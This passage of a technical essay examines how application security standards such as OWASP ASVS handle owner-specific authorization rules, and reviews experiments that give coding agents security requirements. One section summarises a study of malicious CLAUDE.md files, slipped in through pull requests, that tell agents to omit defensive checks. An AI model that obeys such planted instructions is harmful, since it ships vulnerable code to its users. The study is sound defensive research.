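The browser now refuses to submit −3, but a customer can still send that number to the server without using the form, so this repair fails V2.2.2. A checker can tell this without knowing whether 1 is the right minimum, because V2.2.2 requires the server to run the check whatever the minimum is. If the shop also accepted returns through this form, the minimum might be −10, and the server would have to enforce that instead.

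Yardeni's slides include another invariant, V15.4.2, which requires a check on a resource and the action that depends on it to happen as a single uninterruptible step. This applies to both the login-attempt counter and the marketplace's last camera. V2.3.4 covers the camera more directly because it requires locks to prevent customers from double-booking "limited quantity resources" such as theatre seats. But to apply V2.3.4, a checker has to know whether the owner considers the stock limited in that sense, and the owner of a shop that reorders every evening might not.

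Invariants can also cover structure. V13.2.2 requires the parts of an application's back end to communicate through accounts with the fewest privileges they need, which covers defect (f), the shared database account. A checker can compare each account's rights with what the service does, which is mostly visible in the code. For example, no shop's product search needs to read password hashes.

### Documented decisions

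OWASP wrote in 2021 that insecure design is beyond most forms of testing, but every ASVS requirement is supposed to be something an application either passes or fails. Where the right rule differs between applications, the ASVS splits the requirement in two. V2.1.3 requires the documentation to state the limits and validations for business logic, both per user and across the application. V2.3.2 requires the application to implement the limits as documented.

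Suppose the marketplace's documentation includes the owner's rule that a refund above 500 euros needs a second person's approval. Using that rule as the oracle, a checker requests a refund of 501 euros and sees whether the application waits for approval. If the programmer typed 5,000 instead of 500 by mistake, the application pays out immediately and fails V2.3.2.

OWASP explains this approach in the introduction to the standard, which is also published in Korean as *애플리케이션보안검증표준* (2025). Rules about permitted file types or business controls differ between applications, so the ASVS cannot prescribe them, but someone must write them down before anyone can verify that the application implements them. OWASP also wanted to give organisations more freedom. Earlier versions had strict rules on when to log users out, for example, but many consumer applications keep users logged in longer and compensate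 with other protections.

The documentation clauses come in the first section of a chapter, and each has a matching clause on implementation. OWASP separates checking that a document exists from checking that the application follows it.

### The authorization chapter

OWASP's *V8* chapter applies this division to access rights. Its aim is for applications to document their authorization rules and give each "consumer" (a user, server or other client) only the access that defined permissions allow. Section V8.1 covers the written rules, and V8.2 covers their enforcement.

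| Written rules | Enforcement | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8.1.1: who may use which functions and data | V8.2.1 for functions, V8.2.2 for data | 1 | Support staff read an invoice only while a ticket on it is open |
| V8.1.2: who may read or change which fields | V8.2.3 | 2 | Sellers see a buyer's delivery address but not their phone number |
| V8.1.3 and V8.1.4: how time, place, device and similar circumstances affect access | V8.2.4 | 3 | Support staff open invoices only from the company's network |

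The marketplace's owner has decided only on the ticket rule. The owner might also want the rules in the other two examples, and would have to decide on them to meet the clauses at levels 2 and 3.

Section V8.3 adds requirements that apply whatever the authorization rules are. V8.3.1 requires the application to enforce those rules on the server or another trusted layer. V8.3.2 requires changes that affect access to take effect immediately, so a clerk would lose access to an invoice as soon as its ticket closed. Under V8.3.3, a service must authorize a request based on the permissions of the person who started it. If the support desk's software fetches an invoice for a clerk, the invoice service must check the clerk's permissions, not the software's. V8.3.2 and V8.3.3 apply only at level 3. Section V8.4 mainly adds requirements to isolate customers who share one system from each other and to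 protect administration pages.

V8.2.2 requires the application to restrict data to consumers with "explicit permissions to specific data items". This helps distinguish the invoice page (c) from the product page, whose code differed only in names. The product page passes if the written rules allow any customer to view any product, but the invoice page fails unless they also allow any customer to view any invoice.

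The support desk case (e) is less clear. One could argue that its code, which returns any invoice to a user with the support role, is an explicit permission. The code fails only if the checker compares it with the documented rule. V8.2.2 doesn't mention the documentation, although V2.3.2 and V8.2.4 do. OWASP explains that documentation clauses have matching implementation clauses, which suggests that the checker should make the comparison.

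### What nobody has to judge

Suppose the marketplace's documentation contains one of these two sentences:

1. Support staff may read an invoice only while a ticket on it is open.
2. Support staff may read any invoice.

Both are rules about access to data, so both can satisfy V8.1.1. The code from defect (e) fails if the documentation contains the ticket rule and passes if the documentation allows access to any invoice. A documented-decision pair can therefore lead to correct verdicts for both the marketplace and the furniture company, but only if each has documented what its owner wants.

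This condition can be stated precisely. Take all the combinations of user, invoice and circumstances. Let P be those in which the program grants access, D those in which the document permits it, and I those in which the owner intends to permit it. To be secure, the program must grant no access that the owner would refuse, or P ⊆ I. This follows from two other conditions:

P ⊆ D and D ⊆ I ⇒ P ⊆ I

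A checker can test P ⊆ D by comparing the code with the document, but it can't test D ⊆ I from those two alone. If the marketplace's documentation allows support staff to read any invoice, a clerk reading one without a ticket is in both P and D but not in I. The marketplace could even turn a failure into a pass by changing the documentation instead of the code.

A documented decision can be legitimate and still leave a risk in place. Yardeni's login-code service has a limit of five guesses, but an attacker could get around it by spreading guesses across several copies of the service. The slides list this as a risk that the business documents and accepts. If three copies each keep their own count, an attacker could make 15 guesses. A checker who knew about the limit would object to this unless they had also read the decision to accept the risk.

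OWASP expects someone to consider whether the documented decisions are appropriate, and its introduction lists this as one use of the documentation. At least one clause, V7.1.1, includes that judgement. It requires the documented session lengths to be appropriate in combination with other controls, and any departure from NIST's guidance on repeated logins to be justified. The clauses in V8.1 contain no such condition. No outside body can recommend when this marketplace's support staff should read an invoice in the way that NIST can recommend how long a login should last.

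A document may also be too vague to use. A checker can't use the rule "Users may access only the data they are authorized to access" to decide whether a particular clerk may open a particular invoice. A lenient checker might accept the rule under V8.1.1 and then find nothing to test under V8.2.2. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends that developers decide which operations each type of user may perform on each resource and then test that the application enforces those decisions. A checker could go through the same user types and resources to look for gaps in the documentation.

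### Process duties and card payments

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (2022) words its design recommendations as activities for software-producing organisations to carry out. Practice PW.1 is to design software to meet security requirements and mitigate security risks. Its three tasks are to assess risks with a method such as threat modelling; keep track of requirements, risks and design decisions; and use standard security features where appropriate instead of inventing new ones.

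The evidence for PW.1 is mostly records of the work. The marketplace's developers could produce a risk assessment, a list of requirements and a signed decision to let all services share one database account. A checker could confirm that they had done the tasks, but defect (f) would remain. An assessor with good judgement might reject the decision, though another might accept it for a small shop.

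A requirement to follow a process can also be binding. Card companies and banks use contracts to impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) on businesses that handle card payments. Requirement 6.2.4 of version 4.0.1 covers software that a business writes or commissions for itself. Developers must use defined methods to prevent or mitigate common attacks. These include injection and misuse of cryptography, as well as attacks on business logic and access control.

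The assessor checks this by examining the documented methods and interviewing the developers, although the wording seems to cover both kinds of weakness. The procedure doesn't require the assessor to find out who may read an invoice, let alone test whether the application enforces that rule. If an agent wrote the code, the assessor would have to interview the people who supervise the agent. arc42 notes that teams can cite ASVS compliance as evidence in a PCI DSS assessment, which would add some information about the application itself.

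### The six defects

The table matches each of the marketplace's six defects with the most relevant wording. Developers could meet the process requirement in the last row and still leave any of the six in place.

| Defect | Clause and kind | What it demands | What evidence settles it | What the owner must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) SQL built by joining strings | V1.2.4, fixed construction | Parameterised queries or equivalent protection | The code | Nothing |
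| (b) MD5 for passwords | V11.4.2, fixed construction | An approved password hash function | The code and the list of approved functions | Nothing |
| (c) Invoice page that checks only for a login | V8.1.1 and V8.2.2, documented-decision pair | Written access rules, and access only with explicit permission | The rules, and a test with two customer accounts | Who may read an invoice |
| (d) Negative quantities | V2.1.1 and V2.2.1, documented-decision pair; V2.2.2, general invariant | Written validation rules, enforced on the server | The rules, and a request for −3 sent directly to the server | The permitted range |
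| (e) Support staff can read every invoice | V8.1.1 and V8.2.2, documented-decision pair | Written access rules, and access only with explicit permission | The rules, and a test with a support account and no open ticket | The ticket rule |
| (f) One database account for all services | V13.2.2, general invariant | The fewest privileges each service needs | The code and the database permissions | Usually nothing beyond what each service is for |
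| All six | PW.1, process duty | Risk assessment and recorded design decisions | Records of the work | The security requirements and the acceptable risks |

### Clauses that only look universal

V2.3.1 requires an application to process the steps of a business flow "in the expected sequential step order and without skipping steps". This sounds like a general invariant. The marketplace would clearly violate it if a customer could skip payment and go straight to delivery.

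In other cases, the correct order of steps depends on the business. A wholesaler might deliver first and send the invoice at the end of the month. A shop might let customers change the delivery address after paying, or require them to pay again because the shipping cost has changed. Two checkers can only agree on whether the order is correct once someone has told them what it should be.

The levels make this harder because V2.3.1 applies from level 1, but V2.1.3, which comes closest to requiring the expected order in writing, applies only from level 2. A client who chooses level 1 can therefore require code to follow an order that nobody had to document. The checker must then rely on what shops usually do, which is enough to catch skipped payments but not enough for the wholesaler's case.

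V2.3.5 requires more than one person to approve "high-value business logic flows". Its examples include large money transfers, contract approvals, access to classified information and safety overrides in factories. The requirement doesn't specify an amount. A 500-euro refund is large enough to need a second person at the marketplace, but a bank might not consider it high-value.

The older ASVS had similar problems. G5 Cybersecurity's *Control Objective*, a copy of the access-control chapter from version 4.0, includes a clause on separating duties in "high value applications" according to the application's risk and past fraud. Clause 1.11.3, which OWASP quotes on the project's page, also called some business flows "high-value", but its examples were authentication, session management and access control. These have little in common with contract approvals, so checkers who learned the term from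 that clause might look in different places.

The phrase would be checkable if the clause required the owner to list the high-value flows and their limits, and required a second approval for every flow on the list. The owner could still omit a flow, but checkers would no longer have to guess whether 500 euros counts as high value.

### From version 4.0.3 to version 5.0

OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard 4.0.3* (2021) opened with a chapter on architecture, design and threat modelling. Several of its clauses covered the developers' work rather than the finished application. Developers had to use threat modelling for design changes, include security constraints in descriptions of features, and document and analyse the system's structure. Architecture is hard to judge as pass or fail because, as the chapter's introduction warned, it has "no one single 'correct' answer".

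Version 5.0 no longer has such a chapter. According to OWASP, the standard now specifies the security goals a product must meet and does not prescribe development activities. Each requirement must have a demonstrable effect on security. The test in Yardeni's slides is whether an application is "specifically less secure" if it doesn't meet the requirement.

The same reasoning appears in *Padding out chapter 4 (access control)*, a GitHub discussion about additions to the old standard. One contributor agreed that a documentation requirement had been missing, but said a proposed regular review was a process and therefore probably out of scope.

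OWASP kept some coverage of architecture in the ASVS. Chapter V15 covers secure coding and architecture, and V13.2.2 limits the rights of back-end accounts. An appendix of recommendations has sections on security principles and processes. OWASP also notes that attackers don't care about a standard's scope, so organisations should use the ASVS together with guidance on development, hosting and operations.

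The ASVS levels changed for a related reason. SoftwareMill's *What's New in ASVS 5.0* counts 131 requirements at level 1 in version 4.0.3, all chosen so that testers could check them from outside, without seeing the code or documents. OWASP's *Roadmap to version 5.0* proposed basing the levels on risk instead of testability. According to SoftwareMill, the new version states clearly that outside testing is insufficient and that checkers need access to internal material. This fits the greater use of documented decisions, since an outside tester who opens an invoice as a clerk can't tell whether the company's rules allow clerks to see it.

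The change makes verdicts on authorization more dependable. A team could meet the old threat-modelling requirement by holding a meeting that never covered who on the support desk sees invoices. V8.1.1 requires the team to produce a data-access rule that a checker can read. But the new version doesn't require the team to look for dangers outside the listed requirements. For example, the invoice page could meet V8 while clerks read anything in the accounts department's monthly spreadsheet.

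### An agent with only the standard

Suppose the marketplace's owner gives the agent the original short task and adds "meet ASVS 5.0.0, level 2", but leaves out the access rules and the refund limit. The agent needs no further decisions to fix (a) and (b), and it can work out most of what (f) requires from the services it builds. For the documentation clauses, it has to invent the owner's decisions:

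- which invoices support staff may read (V8.1.1)
- which fields of an order sellers may see or change (V8.1.2)
- what range of quantities the checkout accepts (V2.1.1)
- what limits apply to refunds, per user and overall (V2.1.3)
- how long a login lasts and how many devices one account may use at once (V7.1.1 and V7.1.2)

Some of these inventions are safer than others. The agent can follow NIST's guidance on session lengths, and most shops would accept a minimum quantity of one. The agent has no comparable source for the ticket rule. It might also leave out the second approval for large refunds, because V2.3.5 applies only at level 3 and V2.1.3 doesn't specify which limits a shop should have.

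OWASP recommends that the organisation, rather than individual developers, make these decisions and pass them on for developers to follow. However, V8.1.1 covers what the documentation contains, not who decided it. If the agent writes "support staff may read any invoice" and then implements that rule, a checker can pass both the document and the code.

The agent could instead treat each documentation clause as a question for the owner, which would be useful even at a company that has already thought about access. The owner's four sentences do not cover an outside accountant who needs the invoices for a tax return. They also leave unclear whether the 500-euro limit applies to each refund or to all refunds on an order, so a clerk might be able to refund 900 euros in two parts without anyone else's approval.

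## What changes when an agent is given the security requirements

Giving an agent the security requirements should reduce specification failures, where the agent was never told what was required. It may do less to reduce capability failures, where the agent was given the requirement but wrote a check that doesn't work.

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DualGauge*, describe a program that looks like a capability failure. It had to serve files from one folder only, and the model tried to confine visitors to that folder roughly like this:

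```python
path = os.path.join(base_folder, name)
```

If a visitor sends an absolute path such as `/usr/bin`, Python discards the base folder and uses the visitor's path, so the program listed a system folder. The model had already tried to add the protection, so reminding it to add one might not have helped.

In most security benchmarks, an agent receives a description of what a program should do, and researchers then run security tests that the agent hasn't seen. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, points out that a low score mixes two kinds of failure, because a program fails these tests whether its protection is missing or faulty. Reading the code can show that a check is missing, but not whether the agent would have written a working one if asked. To test this directly, Farinha gave the same agent the same tasks with the requirements stated.

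### How the agent received its requirements

Farinha had written a manual of security requirements for applications at three levels of risk. He turned it into a database in which each requirement has a fixed identifier and links to the controls that would implement it. A server makes the database available through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. For each task:

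1. The agent sends the server the text of the task and a risk level. Farinha used the middle level throughout.
2. The server matches words in the task to ten subject areas, such as input validation, and selects the requirements for that level.
3. It returns their identifiers, names and sources, along with the evidence that a checker should look for. It returns no code.
4. The agent writes the program.

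One task was to write a function that calculates the *n*th Fibonacci number. The server returned 15 basic requirements, including "general validation of external input", and the agent added a rule that *n* must not exceed 100,000. The version written without the requirements had no upper limit, and when tested with 10¹⁵, it ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds. None of the requirement names that Farinha quotes includes a limit, so the agent chose the number itself. That does little harm in a Fibonacci function, but an agent that chose the marketplace's refund limit this way would be guessing the owner's policy.

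The server's answers were also long, at 45,000 to 76,000 characters. In 41 of the 59 sessions in the first experiment, Claude Code saved the answer to a file and the agent read only part of it.

### Results on two benchmarks

The first benchmark, DualGauge, consists of short programming tasks described in plain text, each with functional tests and security tests. A language model judges the security tests, because a program's output doesn't always show whether an attack succeeded. For example, two programs may both return nothing when a visitor requests a forbidden file, even though one opened the file first. Farinha had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 complete 59 Python tasks, once with the requirements and once without.

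The second benchmark, *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), contains specifications for 28 web back ends, such as a forum and a shopping cart. It tests whether each finished application works and then attacks it with real exploits. In Farinha's main run, a separate agent first fetched the requirements and removed those it considered irrelevant, typically leaving 18 out of 39. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote each application in a single response.

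| Measure | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **DualGauge, 59 tasks** | | |
| Passed all security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| Passed all functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
| Passed both | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |
| **BaxBench, 28 scenarios** | | |
| Functionally correct | 26 | 21 |
| Functionally correct, with no successful exploit | 17 | 18 |
| Share of correct applications with no successful exploit | 65% | 86% |

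The security gain on DualGauge is too large to attribute to chance. With the requirements, 23 tasks went from failing at least one security test to passing them all, and only three did the reverse. The share of individual security tests passed rose from 77.4 to 93.0 percent.

Before the final run, Farinha chose the number of tasks that passed both kinds of test as his main result. That number rose from 12 to 18, but the increase is not statistically significant (p = 0.109). If the requirements had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in nine.

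On BaxBench, the share of correct applications that were also secure rose from 65 to 86 percent, mostly because fewer applications were correct. The number of correct applications fell from 26 to 21, while the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

Farinha also compared the 17 scenarios in which all the security tests finished for both versions. In four of them, only the version written without the requirements was insecure, and the reverse never happened. This agrees with the DualGauge result, but four cases are too few to be sure (p = 0.125). When Claude Code wrote the applications instead, the number that were correct and secure fell from 16 to 15 with FastAPI and from 18 to 16 with Flask.

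### Stricter code and the functional tests

In the main BaxBench run, six applications failed functional tests with the requirements that they had passed without them. Two contained ordinary errors. One rejected every valid expression, and the other used a library that wasn't installed. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed:

- One refused to start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplies.
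- One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`.
- One rejected a request that didn't declare its content type.
- One rejected a login request because it contained a field that the specification doesn't list.

Farinha attributes most of this to the tests, which used weak passwords such as `pass1`. He reran the applications from the Claude Code runs with longer passwords and secrets and with valid card numbers. On FastAPI, 20 applications written with the requirements were then correct and secure, compared with 17 written without them. On Flask, both groups had 19. However, he chose these changes after seeing the original results.

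The rule that rejected the login may suit most applications and still be wrong for this marketplace. If its mobile app sent an extra field when customers logged in, the rule would lock them out, and the owner would reasonably call that a defect.

On DualGauge, 17 of the 23 tasks that newly passed all their security tests failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of these 17 failures to tests that conflict with a security requirement, four to details that the task never stated, four to the test environment and two to mistakes in the code. He made these judgements alone, after the experiment.

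### How much the experiment can show

Farinha designed the manual, the database and the server that he tested, so he has an interest in their success. He published the materials, used other researchers' benchmarks, and finished the database before working with either benchmark. But he recorded the experimental plan himself and did not register it with anyone else. He also revised the agent's instructions over one day of trial runs on DualGauge, and those trials included 33 of the 59 tasks in the final experiment. This could have made the instructions fit those tasks better than they would fit new ones.

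Each experiment used one model and one solution per task. Farinha calculates that with only 28 scenarios, he had about a 14 percent chance of detecting a 12.5-percentage-point improvement in the joint measure. The lack of a significant improvement on BaxBench is therefore only weak evidence about whether the requirements help.

Farinha also lacks a comparison with a simple security reminder. BaxBench has three standard prompts. The first leaves security out, the second adds a general sentence telling the model to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, and the third also lists the weaknesses that the exploits target. Farinha used only the first and third. In the benchmark's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, 56 percent of applications were correct and secure with no reminder, 66 percent with the general sentence and 69 percent with the list. The general sentence alone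 produced about four fifths of the improvement. Some of the gain that Farinha measured might also have come from any mention of security, regardless of what the database contained.

The absolute percentages depend heavily on the setup. Without help, Farinha's agent passed all security tests in 44.1 percent of the DualGauge tasks. Patir and colleagues, who used more tasks and a different judge, report 19.4 percent for Claude Code with the same model in Python.

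### Which weaknesses improved

On DualGauge, Farinha reports the largest gains for three weaknesses:

| Weakness | Tests passed without requirements | Tests passed with requirements | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 16 | 30 | 34 |
| Log injection | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Cross-site scripting | 14 | 19 | 19 |

Three pattern-level weaknesses account for 28 of the 58 additional security tests that the agent passed. One of them is log injection, in which an attacker's input creates false entries in a program's log.

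Log injection looks like a specification failure, since the agent never prevented it without the requirements and always did with them. Path traversal is harder to classify. Patir and colleagues examined a sample of failed programs and concluded that models usually apply the relevant protection, but incompletely. In nine of ten failures to control input, the code had a guard that didn't stop the attack. Yet Farinha's requirements nearly doubled the number of path traversal tests passed. An agent may implement a protection more carefully when a requirement names it. If so, some apparent capability failures are partly specification failures.

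DualGauge can't show whether the requirements help with rules like the marketplace's open ticket. Patir and colleagues deliberately included only attacks that no deployment could accept, so that the right result never depends on how someone uses the program. This makes the verdicts more reliable but excludes any rule that two owners might disagree about.

BaxBench comes a little closer. Ten of its 28 scenarios list improper access control or incorrect authorization among their possible weaknesses. One is a service for storing secrets, where presumably no user should be able to read another's. But nearly every owner would want that restriction. Farinha also doesn't report results for these weaknesses separately, so his figures don't show whether conventional authorization, like the check missing from the marketplace's invoice page (c), improved.

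Farinha's server also could not have supplied the ticket rule, because it received only the text of the task and Farinha had written the manual before any of the applications existed. For the marketplace's short task, the server might have returned a requirement to check access to every invoice, but the agent would still have had to decide which invoices a support clerk may read.

Farinha also searched the BaxBench programs for protections that the exploits don't test. The table shows how many programs out of 28 contained each protection.

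| Protection | No requirements | List of tested weaknesses | Farinha's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on requests or resources | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| General handler for unexpected errors | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Public API documentation switched off | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Maximum field lengths | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Keeping sensitive data out of logs | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Lockout after failed logins | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Agents often omit such protections when nobody asks for them, as the tests of whole applications showed with login limits. A general list of requirements seems to be a good remedy. But none of these protections depends on the owner's decision about who may do what.

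### Security instructions in repository files

A simpler way to deliver requirements is to write them in a project's standing instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested how much such a file can influence an agent's code, but with harmful instructions, which an attacker might slip into a project through a pull request.

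The researchers used SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in missing code in a real C or C++ project. The result counts as secure if an input known to crash the flawed version doesn't crash the new one. They chose 36 tasks covering 12 types of weakness and wrote two instruction files for each type. One file recommended leaving out defensive checks as good engineering, and the other demanded that the agent leave them out. They ran two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two models.

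The files had no clear effect. Across the three setups, the share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons. In 15 of the 204 matched pairs of solutions, only the one written with the file was secure, and in another 15 only the one written without it was.

This suggests that two attempts at the same task often differ by chance. Farinha also generated one solution per task, so a difference of one or two applications on BaxBench means very little. But chance is very unlikely to explain the 23 improvements and three losses on DualGauge.

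Helpful instructions may still work, since a model may resist a request to remove safety checks but follow one to add them. The researchers ran each task only once in each condition and did not include a harmless file for comparison. The tasks also concern weaknesses in C and C++ code, not rules about users and their permissions.

Claude Code mentioned the instruction file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one case it reported that it had added no extra checks, as instructed in CLAUDE.md, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. OpenCode rarely mentioned the file to the user. Its models sometimes identified the file as an attack in their reasoning, but even then they didn't reliably write secure code.

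*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested helpful instructions, but in prompts rather than in a repository file. The prompts asked several models for secure Python code and named the weaknesses that the researchers would test for. The models still produced code with a weakness 23 percent of the time. This is probably higher than the rate for ordinary tasks, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which models fail.

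A program then repeatedly rewrote the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's request, using Semgrep's warnings about the code each version produced. The final prompts reduced the rate of weaknesses by up to 48 percent and also helped on 203 tasks taken from real sessions with coding agents. Semgrep was used both to guide the rewriting and to measure the result, so the prompts may partly have led the models to avoid code that Semgrep recognises.

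These results complicate the distinction between specification and capability failures. If a model fails when given only the name of a weakness but succeeds when given detailed advice on avoiding it, the failure was partly one of specification, even though the prompt named the weakness. The marketplace owner's requirements could differ in the same way, from "protect customers' invoices" to a statement of exactly when support staff may open one.

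### Written rules and enforced controls

The model has to interpret an instruction file, however well it is worded. Claude Code also has built-in controls, which can block a command, a file or a network address whatever the model decides. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026 to see how many of their security rules such a control could enforce.

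A program extracted sentences with words like "must" and "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4 to 16 percent of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. Yan considers the figure under the strictest standard, 4.4 percent, the best estimate.

For example, a permission setting can block the command `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets", because the controls don't examine the content of a commit. The file doesn't show the developer which of the two rules Claude Code can enforce. A rule without a matching control may still have some protection, since Yan didn't look at other checks a team might run, such as a tool that scans commits for passwords. The method also found only about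 two thirds of the security rules in the files.

The marketplace's CLAUDE.md might include the rule "support staff may read an invoice only while a ticket on it is open". This rule applies to the marketplace once it is running, but Claude Code's permission settings limit only what the agent does while it works. The agent could obey all of those settings and still write an invoice page that doesn't check for an open ticket.

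### Tracing each requirement to the code

Once an agent has received its requirements, Farinha distinguishes three reasons why it might still fail a test:

- *Capability:* the agent implemented a stated requirement incorrectly, as with the program that rejected every valid expression.
- *Coverage:* the database had no requirement for the weakness. In one BaxBench scenario, none of the 41 requirements mentioned that a badly chosen search pattern can keep a server busy for a very long time, and the program failed that test.
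- *The test:* the program met the requirement but the test rejected it, as with the minimum password length.

To count these separately, he proposes measuring conformance. If *R* is the set of requirements that apply to a task and *S* is the set of those that the code satisfies, then

conformance = |S| / |R|

Each requirement in *S* needs a trace, meaning a reference to the code that implements it. A reviewer could then find the relevant lines without searching the whole program, and see which requirements have no trace.

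Farinha's agents had already produced something like this, because they often put requirement identifiers in comments. In the main BaxBench run, 27 of the 28 programs written with the requirements did so, with 468 references in total. Only four of those references were to identifiers the model hadn't received. Farinha then searched the programs for the protections matching 15 identifiers that each correspond to a single protection. For 192 of 202 references (95 percent), the protection was somewhere in the same file.

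This establishes presence but not adequacy. A text search can find a login lockout but can't tell whether an attacker can get around it. Suppose the marketplace's requirements included one called AC-1, "restrict access to invoices". The agent might write:

```python
# AC-1: restrict access to invoices
if user.role == "support":
    return invoice
```

Support staff can still read every invoice, which is defect (e), even though the comment refers to a real requirement and a search would find an access check in the file. The comment could also make the code look safer than it is. In two of 371 security verdicts on DualGauge, the language model judge gave a requirement identifier in a code comment as its reason for passing the code.

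Farinha plans a fuller version in which researchers take *R* from published standards. Scanners would check the requirements they can recognise from code patterns, and experts would judge the rest from a checklist, without knowing which version they were reading. This would test adequacy as well as presence.

However, a score based on *R* covers only what *R* contains. If the requirements come from published standards, the marketplace could score 100 percent even if the agent had invented its access rules. To catch defect (e), someone would have to add the owner's sentence about open tickets to *R*, in a form precise enough for a checker to apply.

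## Writing the policy down so that a machine can check it

Once the marketplace's requirements include the owner's sentence about open tickets, a program can do much of the checking. This is the best reason to doubt that review is the only option where a general standard gives no answer. The two-clients argument applied to a checker who lacked the owner's policy, but the owner can supply that policy.

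### From the owner's sentences to nine requests

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends keeping an authorization matrix, a table of features and the roles that may use them, in a file that both people and programs can read. Some matrices have a third dimension, data, for rules that depend on the particular record. The marketplace needs this dimension because a buyer is allowed to read only some invoices.

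| Role | Action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor who has not logged in | Read an invoice | Never |
| Buyer | Read an invoice | The invoice names this user as the buyer |
| Seller | Read an invoice | The invoice names this user as the seller |
| Support staff | Read an invoice | A ticket on this invoice is open |

A tester can turn each condition into requests that should succeed and requests that should fail. The last column shows how the application the agent delivered would respond.

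| Request | Who asks for invoice 17 | Correct response | Delivered application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A visitor who has not logged in | Refuse | Refuses |
| 2 | Its buyer | Show | Shows |
| 3 | Another buyer | Refuse | **Shows** |
| 4 | Its seller | Show | Shows |
| 5 | Another seller | Refuse | **Shows** |
| 6 | A clerk, with an open ticket on invoice 17 | Show | Shows |
| 7 | A clerk, with no ticket | Refuse | **Shows** |
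| 8 | A clerk, with only a closed ticket on invoice 17 | Refuse | **Shows** |
| 9 | A clerk, with an open ticket on invoice 18 only | Refuse | **Shows** |

The furniture company, whose support desk may read everything, would need only one request for its clerks and six in total. The ticket condition therefore adds three. If the application has four ways to get at an invoice (view, download, print and email), the tester should try each request on all four, which makes 36 tests instead of 24. That costs almost nothing, because a short loop can run them all:

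```python
for user, ticket, expected in CASES:
    for path in INVOICE_PATHS:
        assert get(path, user, ticket).status == expected
```

OWASP provides a sample program of this sort. It calls every service under every role and reports an error if a service accepts a role that the matrix excludes or rejects one that it includes. The sample always requests message number 1, so it doesn't test conditions like ownership, and the marketplace's tester would have to add those tests. OWASP recommends running such tests for every release. In its view, most authorization problems arise when developers add or change a feature without working out how that affects existing permissions.

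Five of the nine requests fail. Requests 3 and 5 expose defect (c), the invoice page that checks only for a login, and requests 7 to 9 expose defect (e), the support desk that sees everything. If the owner also writes down the permitted range of quantities, a test that orders minus three lamps catches defect (d).

These tests don't catch the other three defects. The search page (a) is open to everyone, so using it breaks no rule in the matrix, and the responses don't show how the application hashes passwords (b). A scanner can find both defects. The shared database account (f) is visible in the database's settings. A program can therefore check for all six defects, two of them without the owner's help.

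However, nine requests are only a sample, so an application that showed every invoice to one clerk would pass if the tester logged in as somebody else.

### Cedar and proofs about every request

Some authorization rules are simple enough for a program to examine every possible request. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present a language for such rules that Amazon Web Services uses in its products. Programmers usually scatter access checks through an application's code, where it is easy to drop a "not" and hard for an auditor to see the whole policy. With Cedar, they keep the rules in a separate file, and the application asks Cedar's engine for a decision. The marketplace's rules might look like this:

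```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ReadInvoice", resource)
when { resource.buyer == principal || resource.seller == principal };

permit (principal in Team::"support",
        action == Action::"ReadInvoice", resource)
when { resource.hasOpenTicket };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the invoice. Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule allows, and a `forbid` rule overrides all `permit` rules. The Cedar team proved both properties of the design in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

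Suppose a colleague takes the owner's words "only while a ticket on it is open" more literally and adds a third rule:

```
forbid (principal in Team::"support",
        action == Action::"ReadInvoice", resource)
unless { resource.hasOpenTicket };
```

To check whether this changes anything, Cedar can translate both versions into a logical formula that is true of any request that one version allows and the other refuses. A solver then looks for such a request. Here it could find one from a clerk who wants to see the invoice for a lamp he once bought at the marketplace. The first version allows the request, and the second refuses it because no ticket is open. The owner has to choose between them, since both fit what the owner said: buyers may read their own invoices, and support staff need a ticket.

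This search is possible because Cedar has no general loops, so questions that are undecidable for ordinary programs become decidable. Cutler and colleagues designed the translation to be sound and complete, so in this comparison the solver should neither miss a real difference nor report a false one. As of March 2024, they had proved this on paper and were still working on a proof in Lean. For their example applications, an analysis took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

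The proof covers the rules but not the application around them. The marketplace's code still has to call Cedar before it shows an invoice, and it has to set `hasOpenTicket` correctly. If it sets the value to true for any invoice that has ever had a ticket, request 8 still fails even though the rules are right. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine also ignores any rule that produces an error while it runs, so a `forbid` rule with an error doesn't block the requests it was written to block. Cedar's validator can catch most such errors beforehand by comparing the rules with a description of the application's data.

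### Pages that nobody can open without a rule

Cedar can't refuse a request that the application never sends it. OWASP therefore recommends denying access by default and configuring the permission check once for the whole application, so that programmers don't have to remember it on each page. It lists parts of the Spring, Django, .NET and Laravel frameworks that can run such a check. In outline, the marketplace's version might be:

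```python
RULES = {
    "show_product": everyone,
    "show_invoice": may_read_invoice,
}

def before_every_request(user, page, record):
    rule = RULES.get(page)
    if rule is None or not rule(user, record):
        return forbidden()
```

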